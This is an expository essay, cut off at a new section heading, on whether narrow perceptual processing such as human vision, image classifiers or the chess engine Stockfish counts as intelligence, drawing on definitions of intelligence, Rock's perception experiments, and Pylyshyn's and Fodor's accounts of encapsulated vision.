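# Whether Narrow Perceptual Processing Counts as Intelligence, and How General Intelligence Is Defined

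## The question and the terms it depends on

Perception is the process by which an animal or a machine turns signals from its senses into an estimate of what is in the world. Psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether that process is a form of intelligence. For example, a person recognises a face in a fraction of a second, without effort and without knowing how. Engineers needed decades to build machines that could do it well, because the image of a face changes with lighting, angle, hairstyle and age. Two photographs of the same person can differ more, point by point, than photographs of two different people taken under the same conditions. Some people conclude that whatever solves such a problem must be intelligent. Others answer that the process solves hardly any other problem, and that nobody calls a person clever for recognising a friend.

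That exchange mixes three questions. The first, about kind, is whether recognising a face belongs with reasoning and problem-solving or with digestion and the knee-jerk reflex. The second, about breadth, is how many sorts of problem the process can handle or could learn to handle. The third, about the bearer, is whether the thing that has or lacks intelligence is the visual system or the whole person. People who say that vision is too limited to be intelligent are using an answer about breadth to settle the question of kind. Others call seeing intelligent because of everything people do with what they see, but this credits the visual system with what the whole person does.

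*On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) treats all intelligence as generating new items from given ones. Under this definition, a neural network (a program whose behaviour comes from numerical weights tuned on examples) and a human mind are two methods of doing the same thing. The definition gives little reason to exclude perception from the kinds of processing that count as intelligence.

Pothos and Widdows (2025) give a less obvious answer to the question of what has the intelligence. In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, they note that a pigeon can find its way home over more than 100 kilometres, yet people would not call an individual pigeon intelligent for it, just as they would not call a person intelligent for learning to walk. Because evolution has given such skills to nearly every member of the species, Pothos and Widdows attribute the intelligence to the species.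 Face recognition looks like a similar case. Pothos and Widdows are probably right about how people talk, but this may show only that people use the word to compare individuals, which is pointless when everyone has the ability. Speaking a language is almost as universal as walking, and few would deny that it takes intelligence.

### Four test cases

Four systems make useful test cases, because they differ in kind, in breadth and in whether they are parts or wholes.

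The human visual system consists of the eyes and the brain areas that process their signals. It turns two shifting patterns of light into a steady scene of objects, distances and faces. It is a subsystem, meaning that it has its own inputs, outputs and function but is part of a larger system. It acts on the world only through the person it belongs to.

An image classifier is a neural network that labels a photograph from a fixed list, with labels such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". It does a fraction of what human vision does, but it can run on its own, and it usually stops learning when its training ends. The classifier and the human visual system are both perceptual systems, which means they turn sensory signals into an estimate of what is in the world.

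Stockfish is a free chess program that looks ahead through possible moves and uses a neural network to rate the positions they lead to. Its developers say version 18 is stronger than any human even on old hardware, and can search over 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. It has essentially no senses, since it receives each position as text.

A whole person sees, may play chess, and can learn a trade, a language or a card game. The visual system is one part of that person. Almost everyone agrees that people are intelligent, so a definition of intelligence that excluded them would be hard to defend.

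### Domain, narrow and general

A domain is a class of problems that share subject matter and that a learner can take on together, such as chess or driving. A system is narrow if it is competent in one or a few domains and unable to learn many others. A grandmaster who has done nothing but chess is not narrow in this sense, because she could learn to drive, whereas the chess engine Stockfish could not. General intelligence is the capacity to learn and act well across many domains, including unfamiliar ones, and it comes in degrees.

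The *Intelligence* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, compares IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with Garry Kasparov, the world champion it defeated. Deep Blue was better at chess, but the entry ranks Kasparov as more intelligent because he would have won in almost any other domain.

There is no firm rule for where one domain ends and the next begins. Stockfish also plays Fischer Random chess, which shuffles the starting positions of the back-rank pieces, and this could count as a second domain or as part of the first. People use vision to judge distances, follow a thrown ball, tell faces apart and read print. What people learn together is a partial guide to which abilities belong together. Most of these develop side by side in early childhood, while reading comes later, with teaching. Vision looks specialized if they all count as one domain, but somewhat versatile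 if they count as several. Claims about breadth therefore depend on how domains are divided, more than the people making them usually admit. However its work is divided, though, the visual system can't learn arithmetic or chess, so it is still narrow compared with the whole person.

### Kinds of definition

*A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathers some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. Many of them differ in what an observer should look at to judge intelligence. Marvin Minsky defined intelligence by performance, as "the ability to solve hard problems", Herbert Woodrow by learning, as "the capacity to acquire capacity", and Lewis Terman by an inner process, as "the ability to carry on abstract thinking".

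The test cases meet some of these definitions and not others. Stockfish qualifies under Minsky's wording, and so does the visual system if "hard" means hard to engineer. (People find recognising a face easier than multiplying two six-digit numbers, but face recognition is harder to program.) Stockfish does badly under Woodrow's wording because the network in Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained its strength beforehand, from training on hundreds of billions of positions. One could reply that the training is part of the system too, or that version 18 already adjusts its ratings to patterns it finds during a search, which is a modest form of learning. Terman's wording excludes the visual system unless abstract thinking can happen without awareness.

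*What is Intelligence?*, a 2013 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI, argues for defining intelligence by performance. Outsiders can measure performance without knowing how a system works inside, and can use it to compare very different systems. People also usually care more about whether a machine can do a job than whether it does so by brute calculation. But a performance measure must give two systems with the same results the same score, even if one of them has memorised a table of answers, and people who hold that intelligence is a kind of process will not accept that.

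Definitions based on learning are also ambiguous, because "coping with the new" can mean two things. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of researchers, gave its participants separate criteria for the two. It described generalisation as success with new types of data and situations, and adaptability as making sense of new environments or handling novel tasks. A classifier that labels a photograph that was not in its training data shows at least a weak form of generalisation, but no adaptability if its task never changes. Human vision handles a far greater variety of images, but its task is still seeing.

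Few definitions in the collection mention perception. F. N. Freeman's includes sensory capacity and perceptual recognition, and N. E. Haggerty's includes sensation and perception along with memory, judgement and reasoning. Both definitions list perception as one component of intelligence, which does not imply that a system with only that component would be intelligent.

Definitions also differ over whether intelligence has a threshold. David Fogel's definition has one: a system may count as intelligent if it produces adaptive behaviour to meet goals in a range of environments, and by implication other systems do not. John McCarthy describes "varying kinds and degrees" of intelligence in people, many animals and some machines. James Albus, whom MIRI quotes with approval, wanted a scale that ran from the thermostat to the most sophisticated computer possible, and from the insect to Einstein.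 It would be strange to include a thermostat on the scale but not the visual system, so the remaining question is how high the visual system ranks. With a threshold, a small difference in where someone draws the line can change the answer from yes to no.

Legg and Hutter thought that most of the definitions they collected agreed despite their different wording. They found three recurring features: intelligence belongs to an individual agent that interacts with an environment, it relates to the agent's success at some goal, and it depends on how well the agent adapts to different goals and environments. From these they built their own definition, an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they elsewhere turned into a formal measure called universal intelligence. Their summary is less neutral than it looks, because it leaves out Terman's inner process and decides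 in advance what kind of thing can be intelligent. Requiring an agent rules out a visual system that pursues no goals of its own, regardless of how broad the system is.

### What makes one definition better than another

A definition is not true or false in the way that a measurement is, and Legg and Hutter concede that it is hard to call any one definition of intelligence objectively correct. In a 1950 book on probability, the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described another way to choose a definition, called explication, in which one replaces a vague concept with a more exact one and judges the replacement by how well it serves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap*, his four criteria were similarity to the old concept, exactness, fruitfulness and simplicity, all of them matters of degree. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (Chen, 2026)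 applies these criteria to definitions meant to cover both people and machines.

Similarity to ordinary use means that the new concept should fit most, but not necessarily all, of the cases in which people used the old one. People once called whales fish, and biology improved when zoologists stopped classifying them that way. A definition of intelligence may likewise exclude Stockfish or include the visual system and still be a good one, but it cannot abandon ordinary use entirely. The time a person takes to run 100 metres would be an exact and simple measure, as Chen remarks, but it would have nothing to do with intelligence.

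An exact definition uses terms that keep the same meaning from one use to the next. Chen criticizes dictionary definitions that rely on "understand" and "learn well", and words such as "memory", which mean different things when applied to computers and to people. He is also wary of "broad", "deep" and "complex", because readers can interpret them however they like. By that standard, the phrase "wide range of environments" in Legg and Hutter's definition is inexact until someone states the range.

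A fruitful concept is one that figures in many general laws. To judge this in practice, Chen asks whether researchers can test for the property with reasonable resources, and whether the subject that does better in the test also tends to do better in similar situations outside it. He reports Carnap's view that numerical concepts are generally more fruitful than comparisons ("more intelligent than"), and comparisons more fruitful than yes-or-no classes. This favours defining intelligence as a matter of degree. But a numerical concept can still be unfruitful. Carnap pointed to psychologists who had defined a quantity with an exact test, then abandoned it after finding no laws that connected it with anything else.

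Simplicity matters least. It helps to choose between definitions that do about equally well on the rest.

The criteria conflict, as Chen's discussion of the psychologist Edwin Boring shows. Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure. This definition is exact, and it has been very fruitful for people, since test scores correlate with success at school and elsewhere. But it leaves out infants, dogs and adults who cannot read the questions, and a visual system cannot take the test at all. The definition is also less fruitful for machines. Researchers have built programs specifically to solve IQ problems, and the enormous amount of text used to train a model may include the test questions, so a high score is weak evidence of any other ability.

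Peter Strawson objected to Carnap's method because he thought that replacing a concept changes the subject and leaves the original problem unsolved. Carnap replied that many such problems come from the vagueness of ordinary language and disappear when that vagueness is removed. Carnap seems to have the stronger argument about breadth, because someone who asks how much a system can do loses nothing when a measure replaces the vague concept. Strawson's objection is harder to dismiss for questions of kind, because a person who wonders whether seeing is a sort of thinking will not feel that a score has answered the question.

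A discussion doesn't have to wait for a perfect definition. MIRI points out that engineers made steady progress on self-driving cars even though nobody could say exactly what counted as one. A single concept can also have different explications for different purposes. A psychologist comparing schoolchildren may well need one that is useless for comparing a child with a chess program.

### What is verbal and what is factual

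Some of the dispute is about words. In *Verbal Disputes*, the philosopher David Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what a term in it means. He opens with an example from William James, in which a man circles a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the tree between them. Bystanders argue over whether the man goes round the squirrel, though they agree on exactly how both move. The argument ends once they distinguish two senses of "going round".

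To test whether a dispute is of this sort, Chalmers proposes banning the disputed word and checking whether any disagreement remains. Suppose two people argue over whether Stockfish is intelligent, but agree that it beats every human player, searches hundreds of millions of positions a second and cannot learn to drive. Without the word "intelligent", they could have nothing left to argue about. Chalmers adds that the outcome depends on the people arguing as well as on the sentence they dispute, so a different pair might disagree about something real.

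A related method is to put subscripts on the rival senses. Intelligence₁ is the ability to solve hard problems, and intelligence₂ is the ability to acquire new abilities. Both parties can then agree that Stockfish has a great deal of intelligence₁ and almost no intelligence₂. They can also ask the factual question of whether a system with much of one is likely to have much of the other.

Whether a narrow system counts as intelligent matters because people use the word to form expectations. If they hear a new colleague called intelligent because she plays chess well, they expect her to learn bridge quickly and to notice when instructions make no sense. The same inference from chess skill fails for Stockfish. A person who found two white kings on the board would ask what had happened. When Stockfish 19 receives a position that fails its validity checks, it prints an error message and shuts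 down. This is a deliberate and sensible design choice that doesn't count against its chess, but the program has no other ability it could use when a position makes no sense. Chen's second check for fruitfulness concerns the same kind of expectation. He observes that machines specialise far more readily than people do, which makes a machine's result on one test a poorer guide to what else it can do.

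Even the verbal part of the question may be worth arguing about. Chalmers notes that words like "torture" have consequences, so it matters in practice what a community agrees to apply them to. The consequences are milder for "intelligent", but it is still a term of esteem, and a company that calls its image classifier intelligent invites buyers to trust it with more than labelling.

Much of the disagreement about the visual system would remain even if people stopped using the word "intelligence". Two people may agree on how quickly and accurately it recognises faces and still disagree about whether the steps from the retina to the recognised face amount to inference, and whether those steps can draw on what the rest of the mind knows. Experiments are relevant to both questions because they concern how vision works.

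## Perception as inference: the argument that seeing is intelligent, and the reply that it is rigid

The case for calling vision intelligent starts from how little information the eyes receive. Many different scenes could produce the same image on the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. A one-metre child ten metres away produces an image as tall as that of a two-metre adult twenty metres away. A dark patch may be a shadow, a hole or a piece of black cloth.

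The shade of a surface is ambiguous too. The light that reaches the eye from a surface, L, equals the illumination falling on it, I, multiplied by the share the surface reflects, R. White paper reflects roughly 90 per cent and black paper roughly 3 per cent. If the black paper gets thirty times as much light, both papers send the same amount to the eye, because 0.9 × 1 = 0.03 × 30. The eye receives only L, which is not enough to work out both I and R.

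People nevertheless see a single scene, and usually the right one. The entry on unconscious inference in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science divides vision into two stages. In the first, nerve cells register features such as colour and the orientation of edges. In the second, the visual system uses regularities in the world to arrive at a scene that would account for those measurements. For example, shadows are darker than their surroundings, and two contours that line up on either side of an obstacle usually belong to one object. Psychologists call these regularities the visual system's assumptions, although how literally to take the word is part of the dispute.

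The second stage takes between a tenth and a third of a second and finishes before the viewer is aware of anything. It can go wrong, as a picture in the entry shows. A blue rectangle covers the middle of what could be two horses. The lines of the back and belly match up on either side, so people see one absurdly long horse, although they have never seen a horse like that before.

In the nineteenth century, the German scientist Hermann von Helmholtz called this process unconscious inference. The term means that a perceiver draws a conclusion about the world from incomplete sensory evidence without being aware of doing so.

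### A worked example

Suppose a picture shows a grey disc, bright at the top and dark at the bottom. It could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. Suppose also that bumps and dents are equally common, that light comes from above 80 per cent of the time, and that its direction doesn't depend on the shape. Shape and light direction can then combine in four ways.

| Shape | Light from | Probability before looking | Bright edge |
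|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | above | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | top |
| Bump | below | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | bottom |
| Dent | above | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 | bottom |
| Dent | below | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 | top |

Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, here amounts to crossing out the rows that don't match the picture. This leaves a bump lit from above, with probability 0.4, and a dent lit from below, with probability 0.1. The probability of a bump is therefore 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.1) = 0.8.

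The shading gives evidence about shape only because of the assumption about light. If light came from below as often as from above, the probability of a bump would be 0.5. Assumptions about shape also matter. If dents were three times as common as bumps, the two remaining rows would have probabilities of 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2 for a bump and 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15 for a dent, and the probability of a bump would fall to about 0.57.

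This calculation leaves out two things that vision does. Vision selects a single hypothesis, since people see a bump rather than a 0.8 chance of one. It also generates the hypotheses to choose from. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Bayes' rule only ranks hypotheses that already exist.

A doctor who weighs a symptom against the rarity of a disease uses the same arithmetic, which is one reason for describing vision as reasoning. But a device with the fixed rule "bright at the top means bump" would give the same answer for every such disc without calculating anything. Getting the answer that Bayes' rule gives is therefore weak evidence of reasoning. Better evidence would be an answer that changes sensibly when other parts of the scene change.

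### Rock's experiments

Irvin Rock, an American psychologist, spent much of his career collecting such cases. Rock (1983), in *Inference in Perception*, called perception intelligent because it rests on "the same kinds of operations that characterize thought". Ludwig and Munroe, in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, quote a 1984 passage in which Rock named description, inference and problem solving as three of these operations, but conceded that perception is independent of conscious knowledge.

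His evidence for description includes a demonstration from Rock's *Orientation and Form* (1997), first published in 1974. A square turned by 45 degrees looks like a diamond, and its corners no longer look like right angles. This happens because the shape people see depends on which part of the figure they take to be its top in the room, not on how its image is oriented on the retina. If you tape a paper square to the wall with its bottom edge parallel to the floor and tilt your head by 45 degrees, the retina receives the image of a diamond, but the paper still looks square. If you then turn the paper to match your head, the retina receives the image of a square, but the paper looks like a diamond.

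Rock and his colleagues confirmed this with unfamiliar figures. Subjects looked at several of them while sitting upright and later had to pick them out of a longer series. Some did the second part with their heads laid sideways on the table, a tilt of 90 degrees. They recognised figures that were still upright in the room about as well as subjects who sat up. When a figure had turned along with their heads, so that its image on the retina was the same as before, they missed it about as often as the upright subjects did. Another experiment used ambiguous figures, including one that looked like a map of the United States one way up and a bearded man's profile when turned. With their heads on the table, about 80 per cent of subjects saw only the version that was upright in the room.

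Rock concluded that the perceptual system forms something like a description of a figure, such as "resting on a flat base, with a bulge on the left". The description is neither verbal nor conscious, since infants and animals see shapes much as adults do. It changes when a different part becomes the top, even though the figure's geometry stays the same.

The orientation of the image on the retina still affects how well people recognise complicated material. Upright print is hard to read and faces are hard to recognise when the viewer's head is between their knees. Rock proposed that the visual system has to correct for the tilt and can correct only a little at a time. He tested this by giving subjects one second to find a four-sided figure among the four figures on a card. They got twice as many cards right with their heads upright as with their heads upside down. Deliberate thought has a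 similar limit, because people can hold only a few items in mind at once.

### Lightness and apparent motion

The experiments on lightness are stronger evidence because they test two explanations against each other. Lightness is how white, grey or black a surface looks. A grey square looks darker on a white background than on a black one, and physiologists had a simple explanation that required nothing resembling thought. In a process called lateral inhibition, a nerve cell that receives a lot of light dampens the activity of its neighbours.

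Gilchrist and Rock (1981), in *Rational Processes in Perception*, describe an arrangement for which lateral inhibition and a theory based on the layout of the scene predict opposite results. A white square lay flat, with a small black tab sticking out from it. A black square stood upright, with a small white tab sticking up from it. The flat surfaces received about thirty times as much light as the upright ones, so the two tabs sent the same amount of light to the eye. From where the observer sat, the white tab appeared against the bright white square and the black tab against the dim black one.

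Lateral inhibition predicts that the white tab will look darker, because its surroundings in the image are bright. If the visual system instead compares each tab with the larger square in the same plane, the white tab should look white and the black tab black. Observers matched each tab to samples on the Munsell scale, on which higher numbers are lighter. With both eyes open, their median match was 8.0 for the white tab and 3.0 for the black one, as the same-plane theory predicts.

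Gilchrist and Rock had also cut the tabs into trapezoids, so that with one eye closed each tab seemed to lie in the other plane. The matches then swapped, to 3.75 for the white tab and 7.75 for the black one. The light entering the open eye was the same as before, but because the tabs seemed to be in different places, the white one looked dark grey and the black one light grey. It's hard to see how lateral inhibition alone could explain that.

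Their other experiments concern apparent motion, the effect that makes films possible. If a dot vanishes and a similar dot appears nearby a moment later, people see one dot move. The favoured explanation was that the two flashes trigger the brain's motion-detecting cells. Rock thought that the perceived motion was the solution to a problem. One dot has vanished and another has appeared, both for no apparent reason, and a single moving dot would explain both events.

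If so, giving people another explanation should abolish the motion. The experimenters moved an opaque rectangle back and forth so that two dots seemed to stay in place while it covered and uncovered them. The dots flashed in the same places and at the same tempo as before, but subjects rarely saw them move. They saw motion again when the rectangle travelled too far to be hiding the dot that had vanished. Most also saw motion when the rectangle looked like a hollow wire frame, which couldn't have hidden anything. Corner fragments that made people see a rectangle with no physical outline worked nearly as well as a real rectangle, and the great majority saw no motion.

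Gilchrist and Rock admit that their problem-solving account doesn't explain every case of apparent motion. Newborn fish and insects seem to see it, and so do guinea pigs without a cortex, the outer layer of the brain. They reply that there are two kinds of apparent motion. Motion-detecting cells may be enough over very small distances, and the problem-solving account applies only to larger ones. Other researchers had already proposed this division, so it wasn't invented to save the theory. But it means that part of what people call seeing may be as simple as Rock's opponents thought.

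### What the word "inference" commits one to

These results show that the visual system takes account of depth, opacity and the position of objects in determining how something looks, but they don't yet show that it infers. Hatfield (2001), in *Perception as Unconscious Interference* (the last word is a misprint for "Inference"), asks what a theorist has to believe to call seeing inference literally, rather than just compare it with reasoning. The theorist has to say what the premises are, how the visual system gets them, how it moves from them to a conclusion, and why reaching that conclusion amounts to seeing something.

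To infer the size of a tree, for example, the visual system would need the angle the tree takes up at the eye, its distance, and a rule that relates the two to size. Hatfield finds three problems with this account. The first is whether vision makes such inferences with the mechanisms of conscious reasoning or with its own. The second is that the inferences would require concepts. Some theories of colour vision hold that it recovers the percentage of light a surface reflects at each wavelength, but it is odd to credit a toddler's visual system with the concept of a wavelength. The third is how a conclusion such as "this surface reflects mostly short wavelengths", which is a statement, becomes the experience of a mug looking blue.

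Helmholtz had an answer to the first two. He thought perception and scientific reasoning both work by association, the linking of things that regularly occur together. A child who reaches for what she sees learns that light on the right side of the retina comes from the left. What she learns works as the general premise of an inference, but it consists of linked sensations, so she needs no concept of a retina.

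The weakness of this answer is that it may imply that no inference takes place. The philosopher George Berkeley argued in 1709 that people learn to see distance by association and therefore do not infer it. In his view, people associate the feeling of their eyes turning inwards with nearness out of habit, without understanding why the two go together. Helmholtz and Berkeley could have agreed on much of the mechanism and still disagreed about whether to call it inference.

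Rock avoided the problem by proposing that perception uses real premises and rules, written in an internal code and following formal logic. But Hatfield shows that this process can't be the same one we use in ordinary thought. People cannot correct their perceptions by thinking about them, so Rock had to give vision its own concepts and rules, isolated from those used in thinking. Earlier theorists, from the eleventh-century scholar Ibn al-Haytham to Helmholtz, had used a single set of mental operations to explain both perception and thought.

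Standards for what counts as inferring vary in strictness. Hatfield requires sensitivity to content. A computer keyboard turns key presses into symbols, and can produce a different symbol when the shift key is held down, but it doesn't infer because nothing in it responds to what the symbols mean. Ludwig and Munroe set a much stricter standard, on which whoever infers must take the premises to support the conclusion and draw the conclusion for that reason. They also hold that inferring is something a person does, unlike an association, which happens to her. They argue that the sealed-off processes of vision fail these conditions and so make no genuine inferences, though it is still useful to speak of inference when describing how vision is organised and predicting illusions.

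Ludwig and Munroe are persuasive about the inferences people consciously make, but they base their standard on those cases, so unsurprisingly an unconscious process fails it. Hatfield sees no reason to rule out in advance that a part of a person could have cognitive states, a question the next section takes up. His standard is more useful here because evidence can bear on it.

Some of the best evidence comes from Rock's *Indirect Perception* (1997), which argues that one perception often depends on an earlier one. For instance, perceived depth determines perceived lightness. Different cues, including the overlap of objects and the slight difference between the two eyes' images, can produce the same impression of depth, and Rock observes that one cue can substitute for another. Perceived lightness therefore depends on the perceived depth, whichever cue produced it. The dependence is also mostly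 one-way, since changing how light two regions look does not usually change how far away they seem. Using perceived depth in this way is much closer to using a premise than anything a keyboard does.

The psychologist James Gibson held that seeing requires no inference or internal representations, because the light reaching a moving observer is rich enough to specify the scene. If he was right, the ambiguity in the equation for L comes from studying one patch of light in isolation. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that Gibson's view has trouble explaining figures that flip between two appearances while the picture stays the same, because the light doesn't determine which one people see. Such figures are rare outside laboratories, though, so they don't show how much ordinary seeing depends on inference.

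### Pylyshyn's reply

The cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn accepted that vision often looks like intelligent problem solving, but denied that this shows any reasoning from what the person knows. *Is Vision Continuous with Cognition?* (Pylyshyn, 1999) attributes these cases to natural constraints, general facts about light and geometry built into the visual system. If the visual system has a built-in assumption that light comes from above, that assumption makes a shaded disc look like a bump, and the person's beliefs about the sun need not be involved.

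A coin-sorting machine can sort coins correctly without reasoning about them. It lets them fall through holes of different sizes, which its designer chose by reasoning about the coins' diameters. In vision, evolution or early experience would take the designer's role, much as Pothos and Widdows attribute the pigeon's homing to its species.

Pylyshyn's test for reasoning is whether a process is cognitively penetrable, meaning that a person's beliefs and goals can change its results in a way that makes sense given what those beliefs are about. Solving a crossword is penetrable, because someone who learns that 7 across is a river will try different words. Understanding a newspaper and working out what caused a noise outside are penetrable too. Pylyshyn claims that a large part of vision, which he calls early vision, is not penetrable. Early vision produces a description of the visible surfaces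 and their three-dimensional layout.

Early vision in Pylyshyn's sense is complex. The interpretation of one part of an image can depend on the interpretation of another, as it does with the tabs in Gilchrist and Rock's experiment. His point is that all this happens within vision. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives the example of collisions, in which people see one object cause another to move. After they watch many collisions, later ones look less like causation, but only if they fall on the same spot on the retina. A change in people's beliefs about collisions would have applied to their whole visual field.

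Rock and Pylyshyn disagree less than their slogans suggest. Rock also thought that perception works apart from conscious knowledge, and he allowed that its rules might be innate. Even without the word "intelligent", they would still disagree about whether vision represents these rules and applies them to descriptions, as Rock thought, or is simply built to behave in accordance with them. Behaviour alone may not settle this, because a well-made mechanism of the second kind could pass all of Rock's tests.

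### Fodor's modules

The philosopher Jerry Fodor gave the best-known account of why vision is closed to the rest of the mind. In a 1983 book, he proposed that perception and language depend on modules, special-purpose systems that supply the mind with information about the world. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009), he listed nine features of a module, including speed, a restricted subject matter, automatic operation and a characteristic way of breaking down after brain damage. A system can be a module without all nine, but one is more or less essential.

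That feature is encapsulation, which means that a system cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind while it works, and has to rely on its input and its own internal store. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, which shows two lines of equal length, one with arrowheads pointing outward and the other with arrowheads pointing inward. One line looks longer, even after a person has measured both and is certain they are equal.

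Fodor contrasted modules with central systems, which form beliefs and make plans. Any belief may turn out to be relevant to a central system's task, so no list made in advance could contain all the relevant ones. For example, someone who sees a friend's books open on the table may conclude that the friend is at home. She will drop that conclusion if she remembers that he flew to Lisbon yesterday, or that his sister has been using his books.

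Encapsulation can make perception faster, because a system that uses less information can finish sooner. Vision is very fast. In one experiment that Fodor cited, people checked pictures against a description and were right 70 per cent of the time when each picture lasted 125 milliseconds, and 96 per cent of the time at 167 milliseconds. Encapsulation may also help by stopping people's beliefs from overriding what they see, since someone who is sure the road is empty still needs to see a lorry on it.

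### Does encapsulation rule out intelligence?

A natural argument that it does is that an intelligent process responds to good evidence, and measuring the lines with a ruler gives very good evidence. If a person measured the lines and still insisted they were unequal, we would not call that insistence intelligent.

This argument confuses how much evidence a process can use with how well it uses the evidence it has. Jurors who never hear about a defendant's earlier convictions can reason well from the evidence in court, even if they reach a verdict that anyone who knew his record would think mistaken. Fodor likewise described perception as a kind of inference whose premises are restricted.

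An effect that Rock discussed shows both the skill and the restriction. A black disc in an otherwise dark room looks white if a spotlight falls on it alone. When someone moves a piece of white paper into the beam, the visual system uses it correctly, and the disc immediately looks black. When the paper is removed, the disc looks white again, even though the viewer now knows it is black. Rock said that perception needs "stimulus support", meaning that it uses information about a particular object only while that information is present to the senses.

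Encapsulation is therefore best treated as a strict limit on what vision can take into account. It rules vision out under definitions of intelligence that require a system to put what it learns to new uses, but it doesn't show that vision is like the knee-jerk reflex, which has nothing comparable to the white paper example. Someone can still exclude vision by defining intelligence to require open access to all one's knowledge, but the exclusion then comes from their choice of definition.

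### Whether beliefs change what people see

All of this assumes that vision is closed to belief, which many psychologists once denied. In 1947 Jerome Bruner published an essay arguing that values and needs shape perception down to its lowest levels, and according to Pylyshyn it inspired about 300 experiments within a decade. Poor children gave larger estimates of the size of coins than rich children did. People needed a longer glimpse to recognise a black ace of hearts than an ordinary card. They read a broken "B" that could pass for "13" as a letter or a number, depending on which the experiment had led them to expect. Bruner concluded that perception is a form of problem solving in which some clues come from the senses and others from what a person expects or needs.

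Pylyshyn doesn't dispute most of the findings. He argues that beliefs have their effect before or after early vision. Expectations direct attention beforehand, so a person takes in some parts of a scene and misses others. People then rely on memory to identify what they have seen and decide what to report. Someone who glimpses a black ace of hearts may see its colour and shape accurately and still call it an ace of spades. The experiments that measured reports and recognition could not distinguish these effects from a change in early vision itself.

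This defence is effective, but it narrows the claim. On Pylyshyn's account, object recognition comes after early vision, so recognising a friend's face, the example that makes vision look most impressive, falls outside the sealed part. Fodor, by contrast, listed face recognition among the plausible modules. One has to decide how much of face recognition counts as vision before asking whether it is rigid.

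Rock's own *Orientation and Form* reports a difficult case. Telling people that a figure is tilted often lets them see it correctly. If an experimenter misinforms them about which part is the top, they are likely not to recognise a figure they saw shortly before, even though it hasn't moved. Pylyshyn attributes the effects of hints to attention and identification, which could explain this result because Rock measured recognition. But on Rock's account, the choice of top changes the perceived shape itself, and if he was right, a belief is altering what people see.

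Hearing provides further evidence against encapsulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes experiments in which a cough replaces the first sound of a word. In "the *eel is on the axle" people hear "wheel", and in "the *eel is on the orange" they hear "peel". The last word of the sentence determines which word they hear earlier, which suggests that the sentence's meaning influences hearing. People who see one flash accompanied by two beeps also report two flashes. This counts against the idea that vision is unaffected by the other senses, though it doesn't involve belief.

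The strength of the Müller-Lyer illusion varies between groups. Western adults are more susceptible to it than many other groups, hunter-gatherers of the Kalahari Desert are nearly immune, and children are more susceptible than adults from the same society. Robert McCauley and Joseph Henrich, who drew attention to these findings, took them to show that experience over many years changes how people see, but not that belief affects vision from one moment to the next. The variation seems to arise in childhood, and reading about the illusion does not make people immune to it.

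The evidence favours Pylyshyn on lines, surfaces and depth, where knowing the truth often doesn't change what people see. His case is weaker for speech and object recognition, where meaning and memory clearly matter and the dispute is over whether their contribution counts as perception. It also appears that slow training can change a perceptual system even when beliefs can't, so its resistance to belief doesn't mean it is unable to learn.

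### If thought is modular too

Dan Sperber and Peter Carruthers think Fodor was wrong to claim that reasoning is not modular. They argue for massive modularity, the view that the whole mind consists of modules, including the systems for reasoning, planning and making decisions. The idea is popular in evolutionary psychology, which explains mental abilities as adaptations to particular problems that human ancestors faced.

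If they are right, modularity cannot distinguish vision from intelligent thought, because thought would be modular too. People would then have to give up either the idea that modules lack intelligence or the idea that human reasoning is intelligent, and the first is much easier to give up.

However, the argument gives less support than it seems to for calling vision intelligent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these theorists use a less demanding concept of a module than Fodor did. A system for planning could be a module in their sense and still have access to information that vision could never use. People abandon a conclusion about a friend's whereabouts when they remember his flight, but they keep seeing the Müller-Lyer lines as unequal even when they know the lines are equal. A theory that calls both processes modular still has to explain that difference.

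### How the test cases come out

The lightness experiments suggest that the human visual system makes inferences by Hatfield's standard, but it does not make them by Ludwig and Munroe's. It is flexible enough to handle scenes no one has ever seen and to adjust at once when a new piece of paper appears in the light, but it cannot use a fact stated in words, except perhaps in cases like Rock's tilted figures.

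An image classifier also turns ambiguous input into a single answer. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science predicts that examining the inner workings of such networks would reveal computations equivalent to the inferences of vision. That is plausible for some networks, but a correct label doesn't prove it. A classifier that identified fire engines by their redness would often be right without representing anything about vehicles. To show that a classifier passes the test that human vision passes, researchers would need evidence that it uses a property such as depth or opacity regardless of which cue reveals it.

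The charge of rigidity also means something different for a classifier. Human vision is encapsulated in that a person knows things her visual system cannot use. A classifier running on its own has no other beliefs that it could fail to use, so its problem is that it lacks the information. The same is true of Stockfish. Its search resembles inference more closely than labelling a photograph does, since it can look ahead, find a reply that refutes a promising move and choose another. It can revise its choice for any reason that appears on the board, but it has no access to reasons from outside the game.

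A person meets even Ludwig and Munroe's standard, because she can read a ruler, for which she needs her eyes, and take the reading as a reason to believe that two lines are equal. The lines still look unequal to her, but she can cut two pieces of wood to the same length anyway.

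## Whether a part of a mind can be intelligent

When a woman recognises a friend across the street, either she or her visual system could have done something intelligent. She now knows that her friend is there and can wave, but her visual system did much of the processing needed to identify the face before she was aware of anything. Ludwig and Munroe's view that only a person can infer would rule out the visual system, while Hatfield was willing to consider it. The choice depends partly on whether words that describe people can also describe their parts.

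### Explaining a person and explaining her parts

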